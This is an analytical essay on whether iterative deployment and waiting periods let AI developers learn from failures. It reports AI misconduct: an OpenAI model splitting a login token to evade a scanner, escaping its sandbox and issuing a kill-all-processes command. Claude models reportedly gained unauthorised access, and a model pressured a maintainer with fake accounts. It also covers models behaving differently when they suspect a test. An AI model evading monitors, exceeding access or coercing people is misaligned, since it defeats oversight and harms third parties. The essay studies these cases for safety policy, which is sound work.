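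In another task, a scanner stopped the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so the scanner never checked the whole token. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence did not.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

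This is the kind of decision cycle Connolly and Wagner described, and it is good evidence that small-scale use reveals failures that tests miss. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker, because OpenAI assessed them itself. It classed the failures that still got through as "low-severity". One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out.

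The best reply to OpenAI concerns the burden of proof. An older statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, also recommends learning from deployment, not just from theory. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected that this statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. A gardener can clip first and look afterwards because a bad clip does little harm. A company that wants to reason this way about a model needs some evidence, before the release, that a bad release would also do little harm. In the 2026 case, OpenAI did stop without waiting for proof of a disaster, but by then the model had already posted to the public internet.

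### The first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers get many tries at aligning weak systems. A weak AI with bad aims can do only limited harm, and people can switch it off and retrain it. Above some level of ability, an AI with bad aims could prevent people from correcting it, and could kill them. Developers can test their methods only below that level, but they need the methods to work above it, where they would get no second try after a failure. The argument supports the larger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that people will by default lose control of a superhuman AI, as described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

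The difficulty is greater than the one facing the hedge owner on her ladder. Each safe cut told her a little about the risk of falling, because the risk was there every time. Now compare two hypotheses: that a method of alignment will hold above the critical level, and that it will break there. If both predict the same good behaviour below the level, then

P(good results | it will hold) = P(good results | it will break)

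and any number of good results leaves the odds where they started.

The best reply is that the two hypotheses may make different predictions. Fortune reports that OpenAI describes progress toward human-level AI as continuous. If so, a system just below the critical level will closely resemble one just above it, and a method that is going to fail should show signs of it early. For example, when OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox, the result was a contest entry. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, traces the book's basic story to online writing from 2005 to 2008, before there were large language models to study. In that story, an AI's values change beyond recognition during "FOOM", a very fast burst of self-improvement.

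This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because gradual progress can still lead to a sudden failure. Gradual progress helps if the failures of weaker systems resemble the dangerous ones and developers can act on them before the next system arrives. The disagreement comes down to these two conditions. Nobody can yet settle whether the first holds, but there is some evidence on the second.

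### Four decisions

Most decisions about AI do not involve superintelligence, and they differ a good deal in how far they allow small steps.

| Decision | Size of a step | Feedback | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release through a company's own servers | The company chooses it | Fast, if someone reads the logs | Access yes, outside effects often not |
| Publishing a model's weights | The whole model at once, plus whatever users add | Slow and patchy | No |
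| Using a new model to help build its successor | Hard to know beforehand | Fast on ability, poor on hidden faults | Only if someone finds the fault |
| Passing a law with a review date | Large, though legislators can narrow it | Slow, often years | Yes, at a political cost |

Staged release is the closest of the four to clipping a hedge. The company can start with a few users, record what happens and withdraw access, but it cannot recall anything that has already left its servers. OpenAI quickly took down the contest entry, but other contestants had seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it. A model from Anthropic, a competitor, produced one of the six. This did no harm, but a company could not have recalled a stolen password either.

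Records also help only if someone reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a further set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, from January 2026, only in August, about seven months after it was recorded. These were tests and not releases to customers, but records of a release can be overlooked in the same way.

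A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, train away the safeguards and use the model where the developer cannot see it. Publishing weights is tree-felling because it cannot be undone, though publishing a weak model's weights may change very little. Users can go on improving the model, so the developer cannot be sure beforehand how large the step will be. The developer can clip first by offering the model through its own servers for some months. That shows how people use the model with its safeguards on, but testers would have to remove the safeguards on purpose to learn what it does without them.

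Using a model to build its successor differs from an ordinary small step in research because each step also improves the tool used for the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an outside assessment of Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. A fault in one model could pass to the next through the code or training data it writes. The company could discard the successor and start again, but it would first have to notice the fault, and the earlier model may have helped write the tests meant to detect it.

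The feedback on this decision is hard to interpret, even for people with close access to it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz summarises, the evaluators explain that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. A long enough series of small steps is also the most likely way to reach the level that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Hedge-clipping is therefore hardest to trust for this decision, even though this is the decision where it is easiest to start.

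A law with a review date is the opposite case. Legislators can correct a mistake by amending or repealing the law, but its results come in slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but political institutions do move more slowly than AI.

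### Does the feedback keep pace?

One way to measure that mismatch is to compare how long people take to learn from an event with how much AI changes in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, track the "time horizon" of AI models for METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, so over d days it grows by a factor of

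2^(d/110)

That comes to about 1.8 in 90 days.

In July 2026, during security tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, AI models acted against real people who had no part in the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, but AISI paused its riskiest security tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of the work. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its findings on why the model had behaved this way.

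| Event | Time taken | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model finds a hole in its sandbox | 1 hour | None |
| AISI rebuilds its test safeguards | Up to 2 months | Up to 1.5 times |
| AISI explains Mythos 5's behaviour | About 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic finds the January incident | About 7 months | 3.8 times |
| A law reaches a two-year review | 2 years | About 100 times |

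By 12 November, less than three weeks after AISI's explanation, Anthropic had published its assessment of Mythos 5.2, which followed Mythos 5 and 5.1. AISI was much like the owner who sees her hedge as it stood two clips ago. Some of what it learned is still useful, because live monitoring helps with any model, but an explanation of why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's project may not hold for later versions.

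The growth figures assume that the trend is real and continues. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, since one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A more serious doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates built on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If Naam is right, people have more time to learn than the table suggests, though seven months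 would still be a long time to overlook a break-in.

Feedback can also arrive promptly and be misleading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, when tested, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model suspects it is being tested, the results show how it behaves under that suspicion, and testers have to guess how it behaves the rest of the time.

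If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 tests, and every test is informative, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and those 960 reveal nothing about its behaviour when it suspects nothing, only 40 informative tests remain. The tester can then rule out only rates above about 7%.

That is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and it may behave the same either way. If it also suspects a test during most real work, its behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour at work. But the remaining 40 tests might be less informative than they look, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

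There is some evidence that suspicion changes behaviour. In a quick experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, peralice added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). With that line, the model cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment used a single artificial task, picked because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

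Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether the true figure is nearer to 0.3% or 7%.

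In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

The less developers can learn from tests, the more they need to learn from real use, which is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. But failures in real use do real damage, so when developers learn less from tests, it is also harder for them to be sure that a deployment is a small step.

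### Waiting between steps

The hedge owner who saw the result of each clip only after a delay did better to wait before clipping again, as long as waiting did little harm. Similarly, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but recommends a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

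Two weeks is enough to catch failures that show up quickly, such as an escape that takes an hour. For rare failures, the number of sessions the company watches matters more than the number of days. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, it needs to watch about 30,000 sessions, or a little over 2,000 a day for two weeks. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so staff could run those sessions by using the model for other work under close monitoring.

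More sessions do not help with failures that develop slowly. OpenAI notes that its long-running models may act on their own for days or weeks. Nobody can watch a three-week task to the end in 14 days. If time horizons keep growing, a fixed waiting period will cover a smaller and smaller share of what the models can do.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow time to find a fault, repair it and test again. AISI needed up to two months to rebuild its safeguards and about three months to publish an explanation. Neither a 60-day nor a 90-day wait would have revealed the January incident in time, and extra weeks of testing may add little when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

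Critics have mostly judged the waits by how long they would delay AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are no longer than this because research would continue during a wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they are not independent. Neither measures how much a company would learn, and a company could learn more during a short delay than a long one.

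Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks that slowing down is the wrong response. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see his own hand. Slowing to 50 would not save the driver, and Häggström now thinks Amodei is offering 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. That follows if the driver can see nothing, but with ten metres of visibility he could safely creep forward at walking pace. The right length for a wait therefore depends on how far ahead tests let us see, and the findings on test awareness are a problem for short and long waits alike.

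Checking the result of one step is also useful only if it can prevent the next. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this, but expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable because people know so little about how to assess these risks. Companies could settle some of these calls beforehand by stating which findings would extend a wait. If a model breaks out of its sandbox on day 13, someone needs the authority to keep it out of capabilities research on day 15.
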